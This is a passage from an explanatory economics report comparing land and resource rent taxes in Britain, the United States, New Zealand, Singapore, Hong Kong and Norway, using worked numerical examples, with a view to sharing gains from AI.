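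In one of the lawsuits that followed, a builder named Lumsden had sold a house for more than the official value of the plot and building together. The tax office taxed the difference as a rise in the land's value, although that value had not risen, and the courts let the bill stand. Builders now had reason to fear a tax on their ordinary profits, which a tax on rent should avoid. In 1914 another judge ruled that officials had used an unlawful method to value farmland, which held up collection of the undeveloped land duty.

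The First World War took away staff and builders, and wartime inflation made 1909 land values useless as a baseline for measuring gains. If prices double and a £1,000 plot sells for £2,000, its owner has gained nothing in real terms but owes £200.

By 1920 Lloyd George was prime minister, but most of the MPs supporting his coalition were Conservatives. His finance minister, Austen Chamberlain, had opposed the land duties in 1909, and Walter Long was in the cabinet. In 1920 Parliament repealed the duties and ended the requirement to value land, the part of the policy supporters had cared about most.

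Opposition from landowners does not by itself explain why the other land duties were repealed. Parliament kept the duty on mineral rents, as *The 1909 People's Budget (United Kingdom)* notes, even though large landowners paid it too and it went through the same war and faced the same cabinet. Unlike the others, it took a share of a payment already recorded in somebody's accounts, so it needed no valuation and raised money from the start. The other duties cost more than they raised, which made them easy for hostile ministers to repeal. Those ministers might have found it much harder to give up a yearly land tax that was paying for pensions.

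Douglas (2005) argues in *Land Taxing and the Liberals* that this government still came closer than any other, before or since, to tackling the land problem effectively.

### American votes on property taxes

American local governments tax land and buildings together, and recent campaigns have mostly tried to cut that tax. In 2024, North Dakota voters rejected a proposal to abolish it. In November 2025, Texas voters raised the amount of a home's value exempt from school taxes from $100,000 to $140,000.

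Taxes were on the ballot in 16 states in November 2026, and about half of the roughly 30 measures concerned property taxes, according to Kiplinger's *2026 Midterm Election Results Deliver a Split Verdict on Taxes* (2026). The most important measure, Florida's Amendment 3, needed 60 percent of the vote and received 62, as Commander (2026) reports in *Florida votes to slash property taxes as Amendment 3 passes*. For non-school taxes, it raises the exemption on a main home from $50,000 to $150,000 in 2027 and $250,000 in 2028. In 2028, the owner of a home assessed at $400,000 will pay these taxes on $150,000 instead of $350,000. Rental buildings and vacation homes typically do not qualify, so the cut does not reach tenants. Orange County alone expects to lose $275 million by 2028.

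Wyoming voted the other way on the same day, rejecting a 50 percent cut in residential property taxes. Marketplace's *Wyoming and Florida voters come to different conclusions on property tax reform* (2026) attributes this to a wish to maintain public services. Campaign spending may also have mattered. *Wyoming Voters Reject Property Tax Relief After $2.1 Million Opposition Campaign* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that opponents of the cut spent $2.1 million, while *Florida approves Amendment 3 tax cut* (Goñi-Lessan, 2026) reports that a Florida trade group for real estate agents put $10 million into supporting Amendment 3. Two states are too few to separate the effect of the campaigns from that of the proposals.

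In Ohio, a committee that wants to abolish property taxes failed for the second year in a row to get its amendment on the ballot. It fell short of its leader's goal of 620,000 signatures, according to *Amendment to abolish Ohio property taxes won't be on fall ballot* (Kasler, 2026). The committee will try again for November 2027, according to *An amendment to abolish Ohio property taxes won't be on the fall ballot* (Payne, 2026).

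American voters like exemptions for their own homes and are warier of tax cuts that would visibly close public services. Neither attitude helps a land tax much. A homeowner's exemption removes both the land and the building from the tax, and it is hard to repeal.

In 2023 Detroit's mayor, Mike Duggan, proposed lowering the city's tax rate on buildings and raising it steeply on land, so that owners of vacant lots and parking lots would pay more. The city estimated that 97 percent of homeowners would pay less, saving 17 percent on average. The plan needed a change in state law before it could go to a local vote, but the bills stalled in the Michigan House for lack of support and lapsed at the end of 2024. The plan's failure shows that cutting taxes for most homeowners is not enough to get a land tax passed.

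Hoskins (2026), in *Opportunity for Land Value Tax in New Zealand*, lists wins for land tax supporters during 2026 in Virginia, New York, Louisville and Seattle.

### Why a federal land tax would have unequal rates

All of these are state and local contests. A national land tax in the United States would face a constitutional obstacle because Congress must apportion any "direct" tax among the states by population. The Sixteenth Amendment lifted this rule for income taxes in 1913, but not for property taxes. The Supreme Court has never fully defined "direct," but its justices have treated a land tax as the standard example since the 1790s, so a federal land value tax would almost certainly have to be apportioned.

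If Congress wants to raise $20 billion from two states with 10 million people each, each state must supply $10 billion. If land is worth $2 trillion in the first state and $500 billion in the second, the tax rate must be 0.5 percent in the first and 2 percent in the second. The owner of a $200,000 plot then pays $1,000 a year in the first state and $4,000 in the second. In general, a state's rate is the national tax per person divided by the state's land value per person, so the rate is highest where people have the least land wealth.

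The rule also limits revenue. If land earns 5 percent a year, the second state's land rent is $25 billion a year, or $2,500 per resident, and a permanent tax cannot take more than that. The first state's land earns $10,000 per resident, but the state may not pay more per person than the second. The two states together have $125 billion of land rent a year, and the tax can raise at most $50 billion of that.

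A dividend does not fix this. If each state pays $1,000 per resident and every resident receives $1,000, no money moves from rich states to poor ones. The tax still redistributes from landowners to tenants within each state, but if AI sharply raised land values in Silicon Valley, none of the gain would reach Mississippi.

Congress could instead tax income from land, as it already taxes landlords' rents. But homeowners and owners of empty plots receive no rent, and in *Moore v. United States* (2024) four justices indicated that a gain must be realized, for example through a sale, before it counts as income. It may be more practical for states to levy the tax and for Congress to reward them with grants.

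### New Zealand's land tax and citizen's income

In New Zealand, the Opportunity Party has just entered parliament with a program close to this proposal, pairing a land tax with a citizen's income. Its *Tax Reset* proposes a yearly tax of 1.75 percent on the value of land only, with a lower rate for rural land, and a payment of up to NZ$370 a week, or NZ$19,400 a year, to almost all adults. The payment would replace most welfare benefits, with top-ups for parents, retired people and others. The party says 70 percent of New Zealanders would have higher incomes and another 20 percent would see no change.

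Its website says the land tax pays for the Citizen's Income, but the tax could cover only part of it. Raising $19,400 per adult at 1.75 percent would require land worth $1.11 million per adult, while all the country's homes, including the buildings, are worth roughly $400,000 per adult. Most of the money must therefore come from the benefits that the payment replaces and from income tax, which falls largely on wages. This may be a sensible tax reform for today's economy, but if wages collapsed, the same 1.75 percent tax would support a much smaller payment unless land became far more valuable.

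In the election of 7 November 2026, Opportunity won 6.1 percent of the party vote, up from 2.2 percent in 2023 (Farrar 2026, *2026 Final Results by type*), and passed the 5 percent threshold for seats. The governing coalition holds 65 of the 130 seats and needs Opportunity's seven to govern (MacManus 2026, *The final 2026 election results are in, but who actually won?*). As of 1 December, talks had begun but produced no agreement (Chapman 2026, *Untangling the spider's web of coalition negotiations*).

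A land tax is unlikely to come out of them. Opportunity Party's *Our Bottom Lines for 2026* (2026) lists five demands that any partner must accept, which cover competition, political donations and lobbying, health, ocean fishing and climate, but not the Tax Reset. Hoskins, who supports the policy, also credits the result to a charismatic new leader, a more professional campaign and voters tired of both main parties.

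The little polling available is consistent with this. KiwiValues' *Who votes OPP?* (2026), an online survey, found that Opportunity's supporters were the only group that clearly backed a land value tax. Its respondents chose to take part, so it is less reliable than a proper poll, and very few of them were National voters. But the sample leans heavily to the left, where one might expect support for taxing landowners, and the policy still had little appeal outside the party.

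### Can better design win over owners?

People who study these defeats usually blame how visible the tax bill is, the difficulty of paying it for owners with valuable land but little cash, and the sudden drop in the value of property people already own. Each problem has a proposed remedy, and the New Zealand plan includes several of these remedies.

A land tax bill arrives as one large sum, while employers deduct income tax before workers see their pay. Opportunity therefore proposes an equally visible payment, the Citizen's Income. Its calculator subtracts this payment from a household's taxes and shows one total. The party suggests counting 70 percent of a detached home's value as land, so a couple in a $900,000 house would owe $11,025 in land tax and receive up to $38,800, before any change in their income tax and benefits. They focus on the difference. Pairing the tax with a visible payment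 seems the most promising of the remedies, but it has persuaded at most 6 percent of one electorate so far.

Owners short of cash could defer the tax until they or their estates sell the land, as Opportunity proposes for retired people. This works at low tax rates. If the government charges 5 percent interest on deferred tax and the price of the land stays flat, a 1.75 percent annual tax creates a debt of 58 percent of the land's value after 20 years. With a 5 percent tax, the debt exceeds the land's value after about 14 years, so a sale would no longer cover it. Deferral also delays the revenue, so the government would have to borrow to pay the dividend.

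The loss to current owners is harder to deal with. The Danish evidence on prices is mixed, but if buyers want a 5 percent return, a permanent 1.75 percent tax should lower land prices by 26 percent. The land under the $900,000 house would lose about $163,000 in value, nearly all of the $180,000 deposit a recent buyer might have paid. Opportunity can hardly deny that prices would fall, because it advertises cheaper housing as a benefit of the tax.

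Introducing a land tax gradually helps less than it seems to. A tax that immediately takes half the rent of a $1 million site lowers its price by $500,000. If the government instead raises the tax to that level in 20 equal yearly steps, and buyers still want a 5 percent return, the price falls by about $327,000 as soon as they believe the announcement. Owners also have 20 years to elect a government that will stop the increases, which tenants have little reason to defend while their dividend is still small.

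Cutting other taxes compensates people who own land and also work. Duggan's plan for Detroit took this approach on a smaller scale, with a tax cut on buildings instead of wages. But once people earn little, as this proposal anticipates, an income tax cut gives them little, and only a dividend can make up for the land tax. This is a reason to start early, while most owners still have wages. A government can then offer them a lower income tax in exchange for a land tax, and raise the land tax and the dividend together as wages fall.

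## Singapore's state-owned land and its reserves

A government that owns land can collect the rent without taxing anyone. The Singaporean state owns about 90% of the island, up from less than half in 1960. It auctions leases to developers, who pay most of the rent in one sum before they build.

### How the state acquired the land

Singapore's main tool for acquiring land was the Land Acquisition Act of 1966, which lets the government take private land for public works, housing and industry without the owner's consent. The state could afford to use it so widely because the compensation rules limited what it had to pay. Colonial officials had already tried the central idea of these rules in 1955, when they fixed 22 April of that year as the valuation date for land they would acquire during the next five years, so that owners would not profit from rising prices.

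Under the later version, owners received the market value on the day of acquisition or on a fixed date in the past, whichever was lower, according to deputy prime minister S. Jayakumar's *Second Reading Speech on Land Acquisition (Amendment) Bill* (2007). The payment could not exceed the land's value in its existing use, and it excluded any increase in value that public works had caused in the previous seven years. Parliament moved the fixed date forward only occasionally. Owners who lost land in 1987 could receive 1973 prices, according to *Can the government really take back your home in Singapore*, from the property website Stacked Homes.

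Suppose a farm was worth S$200,000 in 1973. By 1987 it was worth S$600,000 as a farm and S$2 million to a developer with permission to build apartments. If the state acquired it that year, the owner received S$200,000. Jayakumar said these limits on compensation made it possible to build new towns, the Jurong industrial estate and Changi Airport "at a cost which was affordable to the State then."

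In this example, the state captured S$1.8 million of land value from only one landowner. If the state did not need the farm next door, the neighbor kept the whole gain. A land tax would have taken the same share from both owners.

In 2007 Parliament switched to paying full market value, including the value of any more profitable use that the city's plan allowed. Jayakumar explained that many more Singaporeans now owned private property and had put much of their savings into it. The state had been able to acquire land cheaply while relatively few voters stood to lose from it, and it already owned most of the island by the time the policy ended.

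The state has also reclaimed land from the sea, enlarging the island by about a quarter since the 1960s. The national reserves pay for this work, according to the Singapore Ministry of Finance's *Singapore's Reserves*.

### Collecting the rent in advance

Twice a year the government announces which sites it will offer. Developers submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder usually wins a lease, which typically lasts 99 years for homes and offices and 20 or 30 years for factories. When the lease ends, the land returns to the state.

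If a site earns a rent of R a year and bidders want a return of i, a lease of n years is worth

(R/i) × (1 − 1/(1 + i)^n).

With an annual rent of $50,000 and a return of 5 percent, the site would sell for $1 million if the buyer could keep it forever. A 99-year lease is worth $992,000, because people pay very little today for rent that starts in 99 years. A 30-year lease is worth about $769,000. A long lease therefore brings the state almost the full price of the land, and the state remains the legal owner.

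The government does not have to assess the site's value, because bidders do so with their own money at stake. This avoids the disputes that held up Britain's 1909 land duties and still delay Denmark's valuations.

The weakness is that bidders pay only for the rent they expect. If the $50,000 annual rent unexpectedly doubles after ten years, the leaseholder keeps the extra $50,000 a year for the remaining 89. This matters a great deal to a government worried about AI, because a 99-year lease sold today would give the leaseholder most of any surprise increase in land rent for the rest of the century.

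Singapore also recovers part of such gains through a yearly property tax on land and buildings, and through a "land betterment charge" when it lets a leaseholder put a site to a more valuable use. In the 2025 financial year, which ended in March 2026, the property tax raised S$6.99 billion. The betterment charge and a small shipping tax together raised S$3.98 billion, according to the Singapore Ministry of Finance's *Analysis of Revenue and Expenditure* (2026). A government that expected rent to rise sharply could use shorter leases, or charge a yearly rent and review it every few years, though each review would again require an assessor to value the land.

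Leases also postpone some political trouble until they near expiry. An apartment with 30 years left on its lease loses value every year, and its owner would like the government to renew the lease for free. Hong Kong, which also leases out its land, has largely given way. Since 2024 it has extended most expiring leases by 50 years without a new up-front payment, in return for a yearly rent of 3 percent of the property's official rental value.

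### Spending half of the expected return

Singapore's land sales brought in S$20.76 billion in the 2025 financial year, about 2.6 percent of GDP, according to the Singapore Ministry of Finance's *The Revenue and Expenditure Estimates for the Financial Year 2026/2027* (2026). The money goes into what the constitution calls past reserves, which the government may not draw on without the elected president's consent.

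Three institutions invest the reserves: GIC, which manages most of the state's foreign assets; Temasek, a state-owned investment company; and the central bank. Each year the government may spend up to half of the return it expects these investments to earn over the long run, after inflation. The Singapore Ministry of Finance's *Net Investment Returns Contribution* gives the reasons for this design. Because the return includes price gains as well as dividends, the institutions have no reason to favor shares that pay high dividends. Using an expected return instead of the actual one keeps spending steady when markets rise or crash, and subtracting inflation protects what the reserves can buy.

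The institutions propose the expected rates, and the finance ministry and the president must agree on them. If they cannot agree, the average real return over the past 20 years applies. Until 2001 a government could spend all the interest and dividends earned during its term, as the Singapore Ministry of Finance's *Government Land Sales Revenues and Investment Receipts Recognised as Revenue* (2021) explains. The present rule dates from 2008 and has covered Temasek since 2016.

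For the 2026 financial year the government expects to spend S$28.48 billion (about US$22 billion) under the rule, which is 17.4 percent of its revenue and 3.4 percent of GDP. The share of GDP has stayed between 3.1 and 3.7 percent since 2020. In 2021 the rule provided more revenue than any other source, but corporate income tax has since overtaken it.

The rule can be written as

spending ≤ ½ × r × A,

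where A is the reserves' net assets, after subtracting government debt, and r is the expected real return. Singapore publishes neither number. If r is 4 percent, and all the money comes under this formula, A must be about S$1.42 trillion, or 1.7 times GDP. The reserves would then be expected to earn S$57 billion in 2026, of which the government would spend half and reinvest half. Past budget surpluses and state-owned companies also built up these assets, so land accounts for only part of the income.

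The S$20.76 billion from land sales would add about S$415 million to what the government may spend in the first year, or two cents for each dollar of land sold. Because the other half of the return stays invested, that amount would grow by 2 percent a year after inflation and double in about 35 years.

Some opposition politicians want to count land sales as revenue. The government replies that a sale only turns land into financial assets, so spending the proceeds would use up wealth. Minister Indranee Rajah added that the reserves do not grow when a lease expires either, since the buyer never paid for the years after the lease ends, according to Petir's *No net increase to reserves when State Land is sold*, on the ruling party's website.

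The government's argument is nearly right for 99-year leases. The state receives $992,000 for the $1 million site, and its right to get the land back is worth only $8,000 on the day of the sale. If it spent the $992,000, it would have almost nothing left until the lease ended. If it spent only the investment return, it would have about $50,000 a year, which is the land rent. The argument is weaker for factory sites on 30-year leases. The right to get the land back is then worth $231,000 at first and grows to $1 million by the end, so the state could spend some of the sale price each year without becoming poorer.

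In either case, spending half of the return means spending roughly half of the rent and saving the rest for later generations. The government pays none of it out as a regular dividend. The S$28.48 billion is about S$4,700 for each of Singapore's 6.1 million residents, but it helps fund the whole budget, including hospitals, schools and defense. Special transfers to households, such as shopping vouchers and additions to retirement accounts, come to S$2.64 billion in the same year.

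### Hong Kong spent its land money

Hong Kong puts the up-front payments it receives for land, called land premiums, into a fund that pays for public works. Premiums peaked at HK$164.8 billion (about US$21 billion) in the 2017-18 financial year, or 26.6 percent of government revenue, according to the Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Major sources of government revenue* (2018).

Then the property market slumped. The Hong Kong Information Services Department's *Budget Speech by the Financial Secretary (11)*, from February 2026, put land premiums at HK$17.5 billion for 2025-26 and HK$18 billion for 2026-27, about 2.4 percent of expected revenue. Premiums have fallen by almost nine tenths, while the railways and new towns they used to fund still need money.

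Hong Kong has borrowed to fill the gap. In the year to March 2026 it spent HK$790.3 billion and took in HK$697.5 billion, a shortfall of HK$92.8 billion. It reported a surplus of HK$11.2 billion only because it counted the HK$156 billion it raised from new bonds, less HK$52 billion of repayments, as money received, according to The Standard's *HK government books a 11.2 billion surplus for the year ended March*. Its fiscal reserves had already fallen from HK$734.6 billion to HK$654.3 billion in the year to March 2025, according to the Hong Kong Treasury's *Consolidated Financial Statements*.

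The fall in land premiums explains most of this. Premiums averaged 3.2 percent of GDP over the past 20 years. At that rate they would bring in about HK$112 billion in 2026-27 instead of HK$18 billion. The HK$94 billion difference is slightly more than the HK$90.1 billion deficit the government expects in its capital account, which covers public works. The government assumes in its forecast that premiums will recover to 2 percent of GDP, nearly four times their present level. If they do not, Hong Kong will have to rely more on profits and salaries taxes, and the Hong Kong Legislative Council Secretariat (2026) notes that this tax base depends on how well workers adapt to AI.

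Singapore's rule would have left Hong Kong with a steadier income. If Hong Kong had saved land premiums of 3.2 percent of GDP every year for 20 years, earned 4 percent after inflation, and spent half of that return, while its economy grew by 2 percent a year, it would now have a fund worth 64 percent of GDP. It could spend about 1.3 percent of GDP a year from the fund, or HK$45 billion, which is two and a half times what land brings in now. But for those 20 years it would have needed higher taxes or fewer railways, which is hard to ask of voters when the land money is coming in.

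### Does the state gain from expensive land?

People in both cities accuse their governments of keeping land scarce to raise its price. Governments do have a motive to do this. If selling twelve sites instead of ten would lower the price of each from $100 million to $80 million, a government earns $40 million more by selling ten. Developers then build fewer homes, and tenants pay higher rents. A land tax gives a government no power to take sites off the market. This difference matters because the case for taxing land depends on tenants not bearing the cost.

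Singapore's rule weakens the motive considerably. Gov.sg's *Why are some revenues not included in the Budget Statement* presents it as a way to stop a government from selling land just to meet its spending needs. Assuming a 4 percent return, ministers who raise an extra $100 million from an auction can spend only about $2 million more each year. In Hong Kong, the whole $100 million is available for public works. Hong Kong's financial secretary, Paul Chan, said in 2025, when land sales no longer brought in enough to rely on, that the government no longer wanted to rely heavily on them and hoped homes would become more affordable, according to RTHK's *Govt won't rely on land sales for revenue* (2025).

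The complaint is still partly valid in Singapore. Most residents live in apartments built by a public agency, the Housing and Development Board, which buys its land from the state. The Ministry of Finance's *Accounting for Use and Sale of State Land* (2022) explains that the state sells land at fair market value because a lower price would use up past reserves. The government subsidizes apartment buyers from the yearly budget, which makes the subsidy visible. But today's buyers and taxpayers are paying into reserves that will mostly benefit later generations, and some of the land came from owners who were paid 1973 prices.

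### Buying a country's land at full price

Most governments would have to buy the land first. Doucet's estimates of the value of American land in 2020 range from $24 trillion to $44 trillion. Excluding the land and minerals that the federal government already owns lowers the top estimate to about $37 trillion. Buying the rest would cost 80 to 125 percent of a year's output in a $30 trillion economy and would roughly double the federal debt. The US could not buy land at a discount as Singapore once did, because the Constitution requires "just compensation," which courts generally take to mean market value.

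At that price the government would gain little at first. By Doucet's lower figure, the rent is about $1.2 trillion a year. Borrowing the $24 trillion at 4 percent would cost $960 billion a year in interest, leaving $240 billion, or about $700 for each of 340 million people. Most of that would be compensation for taking on the risk that rents will fall. The sellers would receive the value of the future rent in cash, so they would be as rich as before. A tax that took the $1.2 trillion would make landowners poorer, and the government would not have to borrow.

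Buying the land pays off only if rent later grows more than the sellers expected. If rent tripled and the interest stayed the same, the government would have $2.64 trillion a year, or nearly $7,800 per person. But sellers may also expect AI to raise rents. The $1 million site is worth $1.67 million if buyers expect its rent to grow by 2 percent a year. If the government waits until everyone expects AI to make land scarce, the price it pays will already include the expected rise in rent.

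A government can start more cheaply by leasing out the land it already owns instead of selling it, and by buying sites before it announces a new railway or power line, while their price still reflects their old use. Singapore's seven-year rule had a similar effect by law, at the owners' expense.

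## Norway's oil tax and its wealth fund

Norway's government owns the oil and gas under its seabed, just as Singapore's government owns most of its land. But companies do most of the drilling, and the state collects much of the rent through a 78 percent tax on their profit. Companies have kept investing despite the high tax because the state also bears most of the cost of each investment.

### How the rate adds up to 78 percent

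Oil companies in Norway pay the same 22 percent tax on profit as other businesses, plus a special tax on oil and gas that takes another 56 percent of profit. The special tax has an official rate of 71.8 percent, but companies subtract the ordinary tax before calculating it, according to *The petroleum tax system* on Norskpetroleum.no, the Norwegian authorities' petroleum website. On a profit of $100 million, a company owes $22 million in ordinary tax and 71.8 percent of the remaining $78 million, or $56 million, in special tax.

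The combined rate of Norway's company tax and special oil tax has stayed at 78 percent since 1992. When Norway cut the company tax from 28 percent in 2013 to 23 percent in 2018, it raised the special tax from 50 to 55 percent to make up the difference, according to KPMG's *A Guide to Norwegian Petroleum Taxation* (2018). KPMG adds that neither the high oil prices before mid-2014 nor the crash that followed led to changes in the system. This stability matters to companies because an oil field can take decades to pay off.

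### Why a cash-flow tax spares the normal return

Since 2022 the special tax has been a cash-flow tax, a tax on the money a company receives minus the money it spends in the same year. Companies deduct the full cost of an investment immediately, and the state refunds its share of that cost.

Suppose a company spends $100 million on a well that will bring in $130 million one year later, and its investors need a 10 percent return. The $130 million is worth $118.2 million today, so without the tax the company gains $18.2 million. Under a 78 percent cash-flow tax, the state immediately pays $78 million of the cost and the company pays $22 million. A year later the state takes $101.4 million and the company keeps $28.6 million, which is worth $26 million today. The company's gain falls to $4 million, but the well is still worth drilling.

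The state is in effect a partner that pays 78 percent of the costs and takes 78 percent of the revenue. The company earns 30 percent on its own money with or without the tax. If the well brought in only $110 million, the company would spend $22 million and get back $24.2 million, which is exactly the 10 percent its investors need. In general, a project worth N before tax is worth

(1 − t) × N

after a cash-flow tax at rate t. The tax makes a good project less valuable but never turns it into a bad one.

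A tax that spreads deductions over many years can stop a company from drilling a profitable well. Suppose the company pays the whole $100 million cost itself and can deduct only $20 million a year from its taxable profit for the next five years. Those deductions are worth about $76 million today, so the company pays tax on $24 million it never gained. At a 78 percent tax rate, the well that was worth $18.2 million before tax now loses $14.9 million, so the company won't drill it and the state collects nothing.

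Before 2022 Norway tried to fix this problem with "uplift," an extra deduction on top of the yearly ones, as International Tax Review's *Norway proposes cash flow tax on petroleum* explains. In the example, raising the yearly deduction from $20 million to $26.4 million would offset the delay, but the right amount depends on the return that investors need. If they needed only 7 percent, the larger deductions would be worth $108 million, more than the $100 million cost, and the company would profit from drilling a well whose revenue was worth only $75 million. The Norwegian government worried that uplift encouraged such wasteful investments. With an immediate deduction, officials do not need to know what return a company's investors want.

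The American economist E. Cary Brown explained the logic of immediate deductions in 1948. In 1975 Ross Garnaut and Anthony Clunies Ross proposed a version called a resource rent tax, for governments that cannot afford to pay refunds. The company carries its costs forward with interest and pays tax only on what it earns above them. In the example, the $100 million cost grows to $110 million at 10 percent interest, and the company owes 78 percent of the $20 million it earns above that, or $15.6 million. Its gain is again $4.0 million.

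The two designs differ when a project fails. Suppose a well has an even chance of bringing in $220 million or nothing, and on average just covers its cost of capital. With refunds, it still does after tax. Without them, the state takes $85.8 million if the well succeeds and bears none of the loss if it is dry, so the company loses $39 million on average by drilling.

The table shows what each tax leaves the company, in millions of dollars at today's value. In every row except the one for the tax without refunds, the company has other income from which to subtract its deductions.

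| Tax | Well brings in $130 million | Well brings in $110 million | Even odds of $220 million or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 18.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 78% on cash flow, with refunds | 4.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 78% on profit above a 10% return, without refunds | 4.0 | 0 | −39.0 |
| 78% on profit, with costs deducted over five years | −14.9 | −18.9 | −18.9 |
| Norway's two taxes, with costs deducted over five years for company tax only | 2.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

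Norway's system is close to neutral, but the ordinary company tax spreads deductions over several years, so it takes a little of the normal return. The effect is small because companies subtract the company tax from the income subject to the special tax. Interest deductions under the company tax reduce it further. According to Norskpetroleum.no's *Fundamental regulatory principles*, the aim is that projects that are profitable for society should also be profitable for the oil companies.

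A neutral tax can still send companies elsewhere if they are short of engineers or drilling rigs. A company that can drill only one well may choose a well abroad that earns $9 million after tax over a Norwegian well that earns $4 million. Refunds partly solve this, because a smaller company drilling the Norwegian well has to raise only about $28 million of its $100 million cost. Letting companies subtract losses on one field from income on another also helps.

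### Keeping the profit in Norway

A high tax rate gives companies a strong reason to move their reported profit to a country with lower taxes. Suppose oil sells for $70 a barrel, and a producer sells it for $50 to its own trading company in a country with a 15 percent tax. The producer saves $15.60 in Norwegian tax and pays $3 abroad, a gain of $12.60 a barrel, even though the oil is shipped to the same place.

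Since the 1970s, Norway has taxed crude oil based on a reference price. An official board decides what independent buyers would have paid for each grade of crude, and companies owe tax on that price regardless of the price on their invoices. This works well for crude because traders buy and sell similar oil every day. For natural gas, Norway generally taxes the price the company received, so tax officials have to check that the sale was genuine. The price a company charges its own subsidiary for a software license would be even harder to check, because there may be no comparable sale.

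Companies can also shift profit by overstating costs. At a 78 percent rate, an extra dollar of deductions saves 78 cents in tax. One common method is to borrow from a subsidiary in a low-tax country and deduct the interest. Norway does not let companies deduct any financing costs when calculating the special tax, according to Norskpetroleum.no. Companies don't need this deduction, because the immediate refund has already compensated them for waiting.

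The state also directly owns shares in oil and gas fields, pipelines and onshore plants through the State's Direct Financial Interest, according to Norskpetroleum.no's *The government's revenues*. Like any other partner, it pays its share of the investment and receives its share of the income. It also owns 67 percent of Equinor, the country's largest oil company, which Parliament founded as Statoil in 1972.

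Suppose the state holds 30 percent of a field directly and Equinor holds the rest. Of $100 million in profit, the state receives $30 million as an owner and $54.6 million in tax on Equinor's share. Equinor keeps $15.4 million, and if it pays all of that to shareholders, the state gets another $10.3 million, for a total of about $95 million. As a partner, the state also sees the field's accounts, which makes inflated costs easier to spot.

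The state's shares in petroleum fields and in Equinor bring in nearly as much as its petroleum taxes. In its 2026 budget, the government expected NOK 302.5 billion in petroleum taxes and NOK 254.9 billion in other petroleum revenue, most of it from these shares, according to the Norwegian Government's *Fiscal policy in 2026*. A country that copied only the 78 percent tax would miss a large part of Norway's petroleum income.

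### Why salmon was harder to tax than oil

Norway started in an unusually good position. Leerberg, Brøvig and Espeland (2022) recount in *Norway*, a guide for lawyers, that a 1963 law made the state the owner of offshore petroleum. Companies found the first big field only in 1969, so nobody had bought the oil at a price that included future rent. Parliament introduced the special tax in 1975, just after world oil prices had roughly quadrupled, when companies could pay more tax and still earn far more than they had planned. Many of those companies were foreign, and Western countries badly wanted oil from outside the Middle East. Norway also had a competent civil service and an economy that did not depend on oil.

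In September 2022 the government proposed applying the same idea to salmon farming, with a resource rent tax of 40 percent on top of the 22 percent company tax. Salmon grow well in Norway's cold, sheltered fjords, and to protect the environment the state limits the number of fish that companies may keep there. The licenses are scarce, so the companies that hold them can earn more than the normal return.

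Share prices of the big salmon companies fell steeply when the government announced the plan, which is what capitalization predicts.

The government also had trouble with reference prices. It first wanted to tax most salmon at the spot price, the price for immediate sale, but farmers often sell months ahead at a fixed price. A farmer who had agreed to sell at NOK 60 a kilo would have owed tax on NOK 90 if the spot price had risen to NOK 90. Farmers stopped signing fixed-price contracts, and processing plants, which depended on them, warned of layoffs. The government then agreed to tax salmon sold under these contracts at the contract price.

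Unlike the oil companies of 1975, the salmon companies belonged largely to Norwegians, including wealthy families in coastal towns where the farms were major employers. The minority government needed votes from other parties in Parliament. It cut the proposed rate to 35 percent, and in May 2023 Parliament settled on 25 percent. For every NOK 100 of rent above the tax-free allowance, the state therefore takes NOK 47 instead of the NOK 62 first proposed. A tax on onshore wind power, which the government proposed on the same day as the salmon tax, also fell from 40 to 25 percent before it took effect.

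Salmon companies kept fighting the tax. The newspaper Klassekampen reported that they gave NOK 18 million to parties critical of it before the 2025 election. The tax has still outlasted Australia's mining tax, which was in force for two years.

### What moving to Switzerland does and doesn't avoid

Several of Norway's richest people left the country in the same period. The best known is Kjell Inge Røkke, an oil and shipping industrialist, who moved to Lugano, Switzerland, in 2022. The newspaper *Dagens Næringsliv* counted more than 30 very wealthy people who left that year, more than in the previous 13 years combined. The government had just raised the top rate of its yearly wealth tax, which people owe based on where they live, to 1.1 percent.

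Røkke's move did not affect the special tax on oil. Aker BP, an oil company in which his group owns a large stake, still pays 78 percent on its Norwegian profit, wherever its shareholders live. Salmon farms likewise stay in Norway, and remain taxable there, when their owners emigrate. But Norway loses the tax on the owners' personal wealth and on the dividends their companies pay them. It has since tightened its exit tax, so that people who leave with large untaxed gains on shares have to pay within 12 years.

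A country that hopes to share the gains from AI could lose a founder whose fortune consists of shares, as Norway lost Røkke, and an exit tax would reach only the gains made before the founder left. The departures therefore suggest that taxing AI fortunes through their owners is risky, but they give little reason to avoid taxing rent from oil, land or fjords.

### The fund and the 3 percent rule

The state puts all its net petroleum income into the Government Pension Fund Global, which it set up in 1990 and first paid into in 1996. The fund was worth NOK 22,014 billion on 30 September 2026 (NRK, *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal*, 2026). Norway has 5.7 million people (McIntyre, *Norway Made $184 Billion In First Half*, 2026), so the fund holds about NOK 3.9 million, or a little over $400,000, per person.

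Not all of the fund's money is spare. The Norwegian Government estimates that Norwegians have already earned rights to future state pensions worth about NOK 11,500 billion, roughly half the value of the fund. Despite its name, the fund has no duty to pay pensions, which come out of the ordinary budget.

The fund invests only outside Norway. If the state spent its oil dollars at home as they arrived, it would have to buy kroner with them. That would strengthen the krone and make it harder for other Norwegian exporters to sell abroad. Investing at home would also draw politicians into choosing which local companies to fund. At the end of June 2026, the fund had 72.1 percent of its money in shares, 25.8 percent in bonds and similar investments, and the rest in property and renewable energy, according to *The investments*, a report by the fund's manager, NBIM.

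Since 2001, governments have followed a guideline to spend, over time, only the fund's expected return after inflation. The estimate was 4 percent a year at first, and the finance ministry lowered it to 3 percent from the 2018 budget. Governments aim to spend slightly less than that in normal years. The ministry calculates that spending 2.7 percent in those years and more in recessions would average about 3 percent.

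Norway's government proposes using NOK 608.4 billion, or 2.7 percent of the fund, in 2027, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år* (2026). The 2026 figure was NOK 579.4 billion, which covered 26.8 percent of state spending and equaled 13.1 percent of the output of the mainland economy, which excludes offshore oil and shipping. Singapore's reserves provide about 3.4 percent of its GDP, partly because Singapore spends half of the expected return on its reserves, while Norway spends nearly all of the expected return on its fund.

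The fund no longer depends much on new oil. The 2026 budget projected that it would receive NOK 521 billion from petroleum and transfer NOK 452 billion to the government. (The transfer counts as NOK 579.4 billion under the guideline, which excludes temporary swings, chiefly a change in collection dates that brought tax payments forward.) The fund was expected to earn NOK 461 billion in interest and dividends that year, slightly more than the government took out. *Oljefonden passerar 22 000 miljarder* (Gullström 2026) reports that the fund's returns now exceed Norway's income from oil exports.

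### What a crash in AI shares would cost

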